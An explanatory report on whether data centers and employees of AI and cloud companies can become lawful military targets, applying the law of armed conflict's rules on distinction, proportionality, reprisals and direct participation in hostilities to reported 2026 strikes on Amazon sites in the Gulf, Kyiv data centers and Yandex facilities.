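# Could AI company employees and data centers become lawful military targets in wartime?

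## What has been attacked or threatened, and which law applies?

A data center is a building full of servers, together with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the servers' computing power and storage as "the cloud", and one building may hold a bank's accounts, a hospital's records and an army's maps at once.

Data centers became targets in two wars in 2026. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, Russia struck data centers in Kyiv, and Ukraine struck those of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Iran also threatened 18 US technology companies and told their employees to leave their workplaces. The rules that determine whether such attacks are lawful predate cloud computing. They depend largely on what a building or person is doing to support the fighting, and there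 is little public information about that.

### Two bodies of law

Two separate bodies of law apply to war. The law on the use of force governs when a state may use force against another. Its main text is the UN Charter of 1945, which forbids force between states except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may fight once a war is on, and it binds both sides regardless of who started it. A state acting in self-defense can therefore commit war crimes, and a soldier in an aggressor's army does not commit one merely by firing at enemy soldiers. Likewise, whether a particular data center was a lawful target in the Iran war or the Ukraine war does not depend on who was in the wrong in starting that war.

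Under the law of armed conflict, the principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants are, for most purposes, members of the armed forces. Military objectives are objects that effectively contribute to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. People often call an object "dual-use" if it serves both soldiers and civilians, but the law has no such category. An attack on a military objective must still meet the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

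Horowitz (2024), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, applied these rules to technology companies in *The Business of Battle*. A company's offices, servers and cables are civilian objects unless they meet the definition of a military objective. Its employees are civilians unless they belong to a state's armed forces or to an organized group fighting for one side. Civilian employees are protected from attack unless they directly participate in hostilities.

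The main written source of the targeting rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally obligatory, still binds those three states. The International Court of Justice stated in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the fundamental humanitarian rules, including distinction, bind all states whether or not they have ratified the treaties. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concluded that the definition of a military objective and the rules on proportionality and precautions also bind all states.

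But customary law leaves more room for argument on some points, such as reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts of war done to make the enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilians and civilian objects, but states and scholars dispute how far customary law does. The dispute matters for the events of 2026 because both Iran and Ukraine described strikes on data centers as retaliation.

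### Military use of commercial clouds and AI

The Pentagon buys much of its computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) noted that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the $9 billion contract. The Intercept reported that Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers for the Pentagon, in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and that Amazon runs similar ones at undisclosed locations. Google says the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data are. Outsiders can seldom tell which servers do military work, and sometimes the provider can't either. Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to see how the Israeli military used their cloud.

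AI software runs on this computing infrastructure. The Maven Smart System, made by the US data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and uses AI to pick out possible targets for officers to review. The US military has also reportedly used Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. According to an article republished by Georgia Tech, a service member's request to Claude usually travels to a secure Amazon cloud that holds secret government data. The Intercept reports that Anthropic built Claude partly on 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. The military therefore depends on a handful of companies, but the buildings it is known to depend on are in the United States, far from the ones Iran hit.

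### From satellites over Ukraine to data centers in the Gulf

The argument that commercial technology can become a target predates these strikes. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, SpaceX supplied Ukraine with Starlink satellite internet, and Microsoft and Amazon helped its government move data to servers abroad. That June, Microsoft reported that Russia had aimed an early cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that Western use of civilian and commercial satellites to help Ukraine was an extremely dangerous trend. He said, "Quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike." His statement combined two justifications, that the enemy uses the object for military purposes and that the attacker is retaliating. In 2026, Iran gave both for its strikes on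 data centers, while Russia's Defense Ministry relied on the first and Ukraine's president on the second.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recorded the first hit on one of its UAE sites at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday, 1 March, which was late afternoon in the Gulf. The company said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By Monday, a second group of UAE data centers had lost power and the Bahrain site was also having problems, as Daily Sabah's *AWS flags power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid strikes* reported. Amazon confirmed drone strikes that day, which is probably why some accounts date the attack to 2 March. It said that two UAE facilities were "directly struck" and that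 a drone that came down nearby damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). It is therefore less certain that Iran aimed at the Bahrain building.

Amazon divides each region of its cloud into at least three physically separate zones, so that if one fails, the others take over. That design failed when two zones in the UAE went down at once. The drones damaged the structures and cut the power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payments failed for customers with no part in the war.

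Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to highlight "the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence ...". This is a belligerent's claim, and no public evidence has settled it. The Intercept found it unclear whether the buildings did military work, civilian work or both, and unknown whether the strikes hindered any armed force. Researchers cited in the Georgia Tech article gave some reason to doubt the claim. Writing for the legal forum Just Security, they pointed out that US rules keep government and military data inside the United States or on Defense Department bases. Moving such data to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorization, and they knew of none. The Georgia Tech article suggests other motives: punishing the UAE for its ties to Washington, disrupting the world economy, or simply hitting large, fragile buildings that had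 no air defenses of their own.

On 11 March a missile also hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. The Georgia Tech article, relying on The Jerusalem Post, says US or Israeli forces apparently fired it. CNN later attributed an attack on an Iranian data center to the United States without naming the site.

### The list of 18 companies and the later Gulf strikes

Also on 11 March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of regional sites labelled "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". CNN counted 29, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that runs its missile and drone campaign, made a broader threat against 18 US technology companies. The Georgia Tech article names 12 of them: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, Intel, HP, IBM, Cisco,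 Dell, Palantir and Nvidia. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* adds Amazon.

The Guards presented the threat as a response to assassinations in Iran, according to Ynet's *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants*. They also told the companies' employees to "immediately leave their workplaces to preserve their lives", as quoted in *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* from the news aggregator Ground News. The quoted wording can be read either as a precaution for people near a building that Iran meant to bomb or as a threat against the people themselves.

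The next day, 1 April, Iran hit the Bahrain headquarters of the telecom company Batelco, which hosts Amazon equipment, and the Bahraini interior ministry confirmed a fire. The Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud operations there and, according to China Daily (2026), called the strike their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms. They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) cited no source for this other than the Guards.

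The lasting damage to Amazon is better documented than any single strike. On 30 April the company said that its UAE and Bahrain regions still could not support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take up to nearly half a year. On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor Bahraini or US officials had responded when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported the claim. CNN later described satellite images of extensive damage to the facility, but some of that damage may date from the spring, when Iran also struck Amazon's operations in Bahrain.

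W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran described the July attack as retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Iran also justified the attack, in a Telegram post that CNN cites, by saying that Amazon supplies cloud services to US military intelligence. Amazon does hold such contracts, but this claim concerns the company as a whole and does not establish what the servers in Bahrain were doing. In September Amazon conceded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region, and that it had lost the resources in one UAE zone.

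### Kyiv in September

Russian strikes had damaged telecom sites in Ukraine throughout the war, including a major Kyiv data center in July 2026, and in September they became a campaign. On September 17, the Russian Defense Ministry said it had hit the largest data center serving the Ukrainian military. Xinhua's *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center* (2026) reported the claim without confirmation from Kyiv. On September 23, drones cut or degraded internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The ministry named two data centers, New-Telco and United DC, and alleged that they served Ukraine's Defense Ministry and intelligence agencies. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, could not verify this, and Ukrainian authorities had not confirmed that Russia hit either building. Foreign Minister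 Andrii Sybiha responded that the infrastructure was civilian and "not a military target", since people depend on the internet for warnings of incoming missiles.

Two days later a drone struck a Kyiv business center that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. Four people died, three of them in a parking lot outside. Datagroup's employees were unhurt, and its services continued from backup sites. This time Russia acknowledged the target. The ministry said the site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, had cited Ukrainian officials who said they saw no sign of damage to military or state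 communications. Ukrainian officials had reason to play down any military loss, and Moscow had reason to allege a military use.

The ministry's later explanations grew looser. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reported its claim on 27 September that strikes on sites of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, had forced soldiers into a "digital detox" by cutting their internet. Three days later, the ministry justified a strike on the De Novo data center by saying that the center exchanged internet traffic in the interests of Ukraine's armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026). Most large network hubs in a country at war carry some military traffic, so this reason would apply to a great many buildings. On 6 October, the ministry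 announced strikes on four data centers, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026). One was Parkovy in Kyiv, which Moscow had already claimed to have attacked in September. By then the attacks had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers.

### Yandex and the Russian sites in October

Ukraine began its response two days after that announcement. Drones hit Yandex's data centers in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on 8 October, in Kaluga on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex has six data centers and had rehearsed the loss of one. It reported that Sasovo and Vladimir had shut down completely and that Kaluga had lost part of its infrastructure. It reported no injuries at Kaluga or Vladimir.

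Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) described failures of email, taxi booking, food ordering and payments, and of more than a dozen outside services that ran on Yandex's servers. Users in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia also lost access (ABC News, *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure*, 2026). Ukraine then hit a data center and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October and a data center serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Russian arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings (ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, 2026).

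These strikes were more closely connected to AI development than those in the Gulf or Kyiv. Sasovo reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models, and Vladimir housed the third. Computing specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that fire, smoke and soot had probably damaged all three seriously. However, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026), Yandex said on 26 October that the machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer sites. The specialists were estimating from outside, and Yandex has an incentive to reassure its customers and investors.

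In November and early December, news about the Russian sites was mostly about repairs. The facilities hit in October had held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repair could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported Yandex's admission that it had permanently lost 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, because the equipment could not be repaired and the affected customers had kept no backups on the platform. By 2 December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Disk, its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

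President Volodymyr Zelensky justified the strikes on Yandex differently from how Moscow had justified its strikes in Kyiv. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and was still doing so. He did not allege in that remark that Yandex's servers supported the Russian army. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider Ukrainian effort to weaken Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need.

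## When is a data center a lawful target?

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective. A data center meets the definition only if, at the time of the attack, it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. If it fails either part of this test, an attacker may not target it, even if the strike would hurt nobody.

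### The two-part test

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, explains the definition in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026). An object contributes by its nature when it is inherently military, like a warplane, which a commercial data center is not. Location counts when the place itself has military value, as with a bridge on a supply route. For a data center, that would usually mean being on a military base, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy at West Point. Most disputes therefore concern "use", meaning what the building does now, and "purpose", which in this treaty means what the enemy intends to do with it later.

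In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (March 2026), Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data center's use clearly contributes to military action if the center processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but does not contribute if it only stores personnel files for the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers. They consider this threshold fairly low, and it doesn't depend on how much civilian work the center does. Similarly, a power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes.

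The advantage gained by attacking a data center must be concrete and military. Schmitt excludes economic loss, damaged morale and pressure on the enemy to negotiate. The United States reads the definition of a military objective more broadly and includes objects that sustain the enemy's capacity to fight, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Most states and commentators reject this reading because almost any productive business in a country at war would then qualify. If an army moves its data out of a data center and has no plans to return, the building becomes a civilian object again, so an attacker relying on last month's intelligence may be wrong about its status.

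### Contracts, ownership and doubt

A company's military contracts do not make all of its buildings lawful targets, because the test applies to each building separately. Since mid-July 2026, Ukrainian drones have struck more than 20 warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelensky first said that the warehouses hit on 18 July supplied components for drones. If true, that would satisfy the first part of the test, because it concerns how those warehouses were used. Zelensky and Ukrainian analysts later gave justifications that concerned the company rather than particular warehouses, saying that it distributes tactical gear and that its losses reduce the Russian state's revenue.

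Davit Khachatryan objected in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) that only objects have military status, not owners, brands or sectors. Lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together because those parts do one military job, but Wildberries' roughly 200 large facilities have only a shareholder in common. Evidence about some warehouses can support an inference about another, but it must be strong enough to show that the other one also does military work.

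Iran's claim that Amazon serves US military intelligence has the same weakness. Klonowska and Schmitt wrote that Amazon's contractual relationship with a military does not by itself make a data center a lawful target, because the building itself must serve the armed forces. A contract can still be evidence that it does. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, gives the example of a facility whose operator has explicitly contracted to host future military AI. That contract is much more specific than a company-wide agreement to sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

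Attackers will often be unsure whether a data center is a military objective. Buzatu (2026) notes in *Bombing Clouds* that cloud providers shift work between sites and conceal the routing for security and commercial reasons. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand. If their information does not show that a building is a military objective, they must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also contains this presumption. Attackers do not need absolute certainty, however. Klonowska and Schmitt describe a judgment that depends on the value of the target, the likelihood of achieving the desired effect, the remaining uncertainty and the civilian harm if the attacker is mistaken. An attacker would therefore need better evidence to strike a data center that serves hospitals than to strike a remote and nearly empty one.

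### Future use and the training of AI models

Lawyers disagree about how much evidence of future use an attacker needs. Klonowska and Schmitt require that the enemy be using the data center for military purposes or be almost certain to do so. Schmitt's July article adds that a data center is not a lawful target merely because it could be converted to military use.

Alcala and Nasu set a lower bar. They argue that a data center may qualify even when no armed force is using it, and that a contract for military use of its equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. Servers with militarily useful capabilities could also qualify, they say, including unusually powerful computers that might run battlefield simulations. They note that states have long treated oil refineries and similar infrastructure as targets because of their military potential. But their example of a powerful computer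 is El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that supports nuclear weapons simulations. Because it already does military work, it does little to show that capacity alone should count. They also warn against presuming that any data center is a target.

The disagreement matters most for data centers that train general AI models. Training produces a model, while inference, or running the model to answer users' requests, happens afterward and can take place on different machines in another country. If an army uses a model that a company finished training last year and now runs on a secure government cloud, bombing the training center would not take the model away from the army. Klonowska and Schmitt state that past training is not enough to make a data center a target, so the Indiana data center where Anthropic partly built Claude does not become one just because US officers now use Claude.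 It would be in current military use if it ran the military's copy or trained an update for a military system.

A harder case is a center that is training the company's next general model, which the army will probably adopt along with millions of civilian customers. Under the stricter standard, the attacker would need firm evidence that the army will use the model and would have to show that interrupting the training offers a definite military advantage. Under Alcala and Nasu's standard, a contract might be enough to show intended use. Even without a contract, the chips might count as evidence, since machines that train language models can also analyze intelligence. That reasoning, applied loosely, would make nearly every large AI data center in a country at war a candidate for attack. The stricter standard fits the idea of intended use better, because what an enemy could do with a powerful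 computer is weak evidence of what it plans to do.

### Backup copies

Cloud providers often keep copies of data at several sites, so destroying one copy may achieve little. Alcala and Nasu argue that copies elsewhere can remove the military advantage of destroying a server, in which case the server is not a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one copy still offers a definite advantage, but a small one that can justify only limited civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), maintains that attackers must assess the advantage independently of any backups.

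UNIDIR gives no reason for this view, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's reference to "the circumstances ruling at the time". Alcala and Nasu's approach also has an odd result. If five sites held the same military data, none would be a lawful target on its own, because four copies would always remain. Klonowska and Schmitt's approach avoids both problems. They also distinguish between stored data, which an army can recover from another site, and advanced AI chips, whose loss could disrupt operations considerably.

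Backups worked better for some companies than for others in the 2026 strikes. Datagroup's services in Kyiv continued from other sites, but a strike the next day forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, interrupting several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Yandex moved work away from Sasovo after the first Ukrainian strike, but its network connectivity still fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026).

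### Shared buildings and civilian harm

Under the majority view, a whole building becomes a military objective once any part of it contributes to military action. On a campus with several buildings, the attacker must assess each one separately. Schmitt supports a minority view that if an attacker can identify and hit only the military part of a building, the rest remains civilian.

States and lawyers also disagree about what counts as civilian harm under the rule of proportionality. As Klonowska and Schmitt explain, when an attacker cannot strike the parts of a building separately, the United States and Israel do not count damage to its civilian parts, but the ICRC does. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must also consider ways to spare those parts, such as a cyber operation against the military servers or a strike on only one section of the building. Under both views, harm to civilians inside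 the building and to people or objects nearby counts.

Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a mixed data center may be indiscriminate, because an explosion cannot be limited to the military servers. They cite a rule from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of international law and cyber operations. But that rule concerns cyberattacks where the attacker could use a more focused cyber weapon, and an attacker with only missiles may have no such option.

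Lost data are harder to classify than wrecked servers because lawyers dispute whether data are an "object" under the law of armed conflict. *Cyber operations against computer data*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, examines this question in detail. If data are not an object, the permanent loss of a company's records doesn't count in the proportionality assessment unless it leads to some other recognized harm.

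Lost services count when they foreseeably cause death, injury or physical damage. Inconvenience does not count, and it is unsettled whether a system's loss of function counts by itself. Klonowska and Schmitt wrote that Dubai residents' trouble with online banking would not count unless it led to something like severe hunger. Harm to patients who lose critical medical care would count, and Moffet and Travers point to similar dangers where water and desalination systems depend on cloud software. However, the attacker is required to consider only foreseeable effects, and outsiders seldom know which services a particular data center supports.

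The US and Israeli view and the ICRC view lead to different results in this invented example. A single building holds 10,000 servers. An army uses 1,000 of them to process drone video and plan strikes, and two other sites hold copies and can take over after six hours. The remaining 9,000 are civilian, and a hospital relies on some of them for patient records and has no backup. The attacker expects the strike to kill two technicians on the night shift and to cause five patients to die from delayed or mistaken treatment.

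| Expected effect | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour interruption of military work | Military advantage | Military advantage |
| Destruction of 9,000 civilian servers | Not counted | Counted if the attacker can identify them as civilian |
| Deaths of two technicians | Counted | Counted |
| Deaths of five patients | Counted | Counted |
| Bank customers locked out for a day | Not counted | Not counted |
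| Permanent loss of civilian data | Not counted | Disputed |

On both views, the building is a military objective if the interruption offers a definite advantage, even though 90% of its servers are civilian. The attacker must then weigh at least seven deaths against six hours of disruption. There is no formula for this, but the deaths would probably be excessive if little were happening at the front. They might not be if the interruption would protect a brigade during a river crossing.

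Now suppose that the hospital has a working backup and the building is empty at night. Under the US and Israeli view, the strike would then cause almost no civilian harm, so even a small military advantage could justify it. Under the ICRC view, the attacker must still count the 9,000 civilian servers, and six hours of disruption may not justify destroying them. If a cyber operation could disable the military servers equally well, only the ICRC view would require it as a precaution. In the original example, both views would require it to save the technicians and patients.

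### The strikes on Amazon, Ukrainian companies and Yandex

There is no public evidence that any armed force used the Amazon data centers that Iran hit in March. Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects if no armed force was using the centers or was almost certain to use them. Use by Emirati or Bahraini forces would count as well as use by US forces, because Iran's bombardment had started an armed conflict with both states. They thought any military use was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because nearby servers respond faster. In the translation they used, Iranian state television described the attack as an attempt "to identify" the centers' military role. If that was the aim, Iran broke the rule that an attacker must verify a target before striking it.

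Moffet and Travers called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but found too little information to judge the US and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran. Their conclusion about Iran is firmer than the public evidence allows, because outsiders do not know what Iranian commanders knew. Buzatu concluded more cautiously that the public record does not establish that the Iranian strikes were lawful.

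Russia's Defense Ministry did make claims about particular buildings, such as the Omega Telecom and Kyivstar data centers. If Ukraine's forces used their internet service for command or intelligence, the buildings contributed to military action. But the statement Xinhua reported included no evidence, and the ministry's joke about a "digital detox" leaves it unclear whether soldiers lost military communications or only their social media. Its claim on 6 October that four centers operated "in the interests of" Ukraine's forces was even vaguer. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies by 8 October. Russia needed evidence about each center, just as Ukraine did about each Wildberries warehouse.

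Ukraine's public justification for striking Yandex was weaker. Meduza reported that Zelensky said, "We hit back. I can't give you all the details." Ukraine may have had intelligence that it did not publish, but on the majority view, damage to the Russian economy is not a military advantage. The presence of AI training computers at Sasovo does not establish military use either. Under Alcala and Nasu's standard, their computing power might help Ukraine's case, but Ukraine would still need to show that destroying them offered a definite military advantage.

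*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications both governments offered. The partisan Russian outlet ANNA News reported their view that Ukraine's strikes may violate the law because Kyiv had not confirmed any military use of the sites. The outlet's headline presented the violation as definite, so its report is a poor basis for judging what they concluded about either country.

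### Strikes in retaliation

Neither Ukraine nor Russia can justify an attack on a civilian data center as a response in kind. Both are bound by Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which provides that civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals". When the United Kingdom joined the treaty, it reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the treaty otherwise forbids. The reservation suggests that the treaty alone does not allow such a response.

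However, a retaliatory motive does not make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful. An attack on a military objective that follows the other rules is not a reprisal, as Schmitt explained in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023). If Yandex's data centers were military objectives, Ukraine could lawfully attack them in response to the strikes on Kyiv, as long as it followed the rules on proportionality and precautions.

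Iran's retaliation falls under customary law instead. The United States disputes that customary law bans reprisals against civilian objects, and the ICRC has not asserted a complete ban. Where customary law does allow a reprisal, its aim must be to make the enemy stop violating the law. The state must first warn the enemy and exhaust other means, the response must be proportionate to the violation, and the highest level of government must make the decision. Schmitt wrote in July that the exchanges between Iran and its enemies had not met these conditions.

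Iran's July strike in Bahrain is also open to the objection that it hit the wrong state. Iran presented the strike as retaliation against the United States, but in his July article, Schmitt limits reprisals to the state responsible for the original violation. That limit is not entirely settled. In his 2023 article, Schmitt noted that the scholar Yoram Dinstein would allow reprisals against an offender's allies. Schmitt found the ICRC's case against such reprisals somewhat weak, but he expected the ICRC's position to prevail.

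### Separating military from civilian computing

The defending state must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armed forces could avoid data centers that serve civilians, as South Korea did by building a dedicated defense data center. They could also keep military servers in separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. Failing that, they could avoid sharing a building with hospitals or banks.

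Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate military and civilian data centers, much as they must keep munitions factories out of residential areas. But the duty requires only what is feasible, taking military considerations into account. Israel, for example, argues that large technology companies provide storage and computing power that its own data centers cannot match. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation. Buzatu recommends physical separation where feasible, and strict compartmentalization of military data and software where it is not. Software compartments may protect a hospital from a cyberattack on military systems in the same data center, but not from a fire that burns both sets of servers.

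Decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them are easier to make before a war. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warned in *Data Centers at War* that these peacetime choices may determine the risks to civilians later. If a defender fails to separate its military servers from civilian ones, the attacker must still observe proportionality and take its own precautions.

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centers should never be lawful targets. Its director compares them to electric grids and sewage systems. But SMEX also urges governments and companies to separate military from civilian computing so that data centers do not become lawful targets, which implies that military use can make them so. Its position is therefore better understood as a proposal for stronger protection than as a description of current law. Under that law, even a power station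 can be a lawful target if it supplies military operations.

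## When may an AI company's employees be attacked?

An AI company's employees are civilians, even if the company works for an army. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An attacker must therefore judge each person by what they are doing, not by the company's contracts or the status of its buildings. While a civilian is directly participating in hostilities, the enemy may target that person, and the person's death does not count as civilian harm when the enemy attacks something nearby.

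The treaty does not define direct participation, so lawyers disagree about how far it reaches beyond the people who fire weapons.

### The ICRC's three criteria

Most discussions start from a definition that the ICRC published after five meetings with 40 to 50 experts each. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, listed three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

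- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

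The Guidance does not bind states. The experts could not agree on several points, and the ICRC took sole responsibility for the result.

Causation is usually the hardest criterion to apply to AI staff. In a drone strike, one person may fly the aircraft while others mark the target, analyze the video, relay orders and release the missile. All of them directly participate because each carries out part of the same attack, even though few of them cause the harm alone. Identifying targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces also count as direct participation. Designing or manufacturing weapons normally does not, because it only builds up an army's capacity to do harm later. This remains true even if the army could not fight without the work, just as cooks do not directly participate by feeding soldiers.

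Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the act, so an employee's private doubts about the war make no difference. But someone entirely unaware that their work is part of an attack remains protected. This could apply to cloud staff who cannot see what a military customer is running. An enemy would have trouble telling them apart from colleagues who do know, as Horowitz, the ICRC lawyer, has also pointed out.

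### The American approach

The United States accepts that civilians lose protection by directly participating in hostilities but rejects significant parts of the Guidance. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015), as revised in December 2016, lists considerations instead of the Guidance's three fixed criteria. These include how closely an act is connected to military operations, how much it threatens the enemy, whether soldiers traditionally do such work, and whether it is as valuable to the war effort as acts that are clearly direct participation. Under the Manual, direct participation can include acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations.

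This could cover more software work than the Guidance does. But under the Manual, workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting generally keep their protection, as do people who merely pay taxes or buy war bonds. Lawfare reported that the Manual's presumption of civilian status covers people as well as buildings, but only since an update that reversed the 2016 text. The Guidance contains a similar presumption.

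### Can a scientist be important enough to attack?

On 13 June 2025, Israel killed several scientists it said had been key to Iran's development of nuclear weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Michael Schmitt, who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, considered whether such people could be lawful targets. He rejected the requirement that an act cause harm in a single causal step. Since 2004 he has proposed asking instead how critical the act is to "the direct application of violence against the enemy". A scientist whose work is indispensable to a nuclear weapon might meet that test before the weapon exists, because merely possessing it would restrict the enemy's military choices.

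Schmitt's argument draws on a dispute at the ICRC's meetings over people who assemble roadside bombs. The ICRC classed assembly as indirect participation and only planting or detonating the bomb as direct. Experts with military experience objected that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan often built these bombs close to where they would soon use them. Schmitt still agrees that ordinary munitions workers are protected. He also argues that a broad definition of direct participation gives civilians a reason to stay away from military operations, which makes civilians as a whole safer.

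According to a footnote in the Guidance, some experts questioned whether a scientist with potentially decisive expertise, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War, should remain protected. A footnote in the American Manual quotes Hays Parks, a former Army lawyer, who considered the Manhattan Project's civilian scientists lawful targets. That footnote is weak evidence of the official American position, because defense officials explained in 2016 that the Manual's footnotes do not express the Defense Department's view of the law, according to Just Security's *Defense Dept Law of War Manual and Its Unintended Readings*.

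Melzer objected that a test based on importance would have no practical limit. He warned that a loose standard would lead to "overly broad targeting policies, error, arbitrariness and abuse". Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), by the legal researcher Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, applies his objection to technology companies. If critical expertise were enough to make someone a lawful target, an enemy could claim the right to kill any specialist at a company whose software matters to the war.

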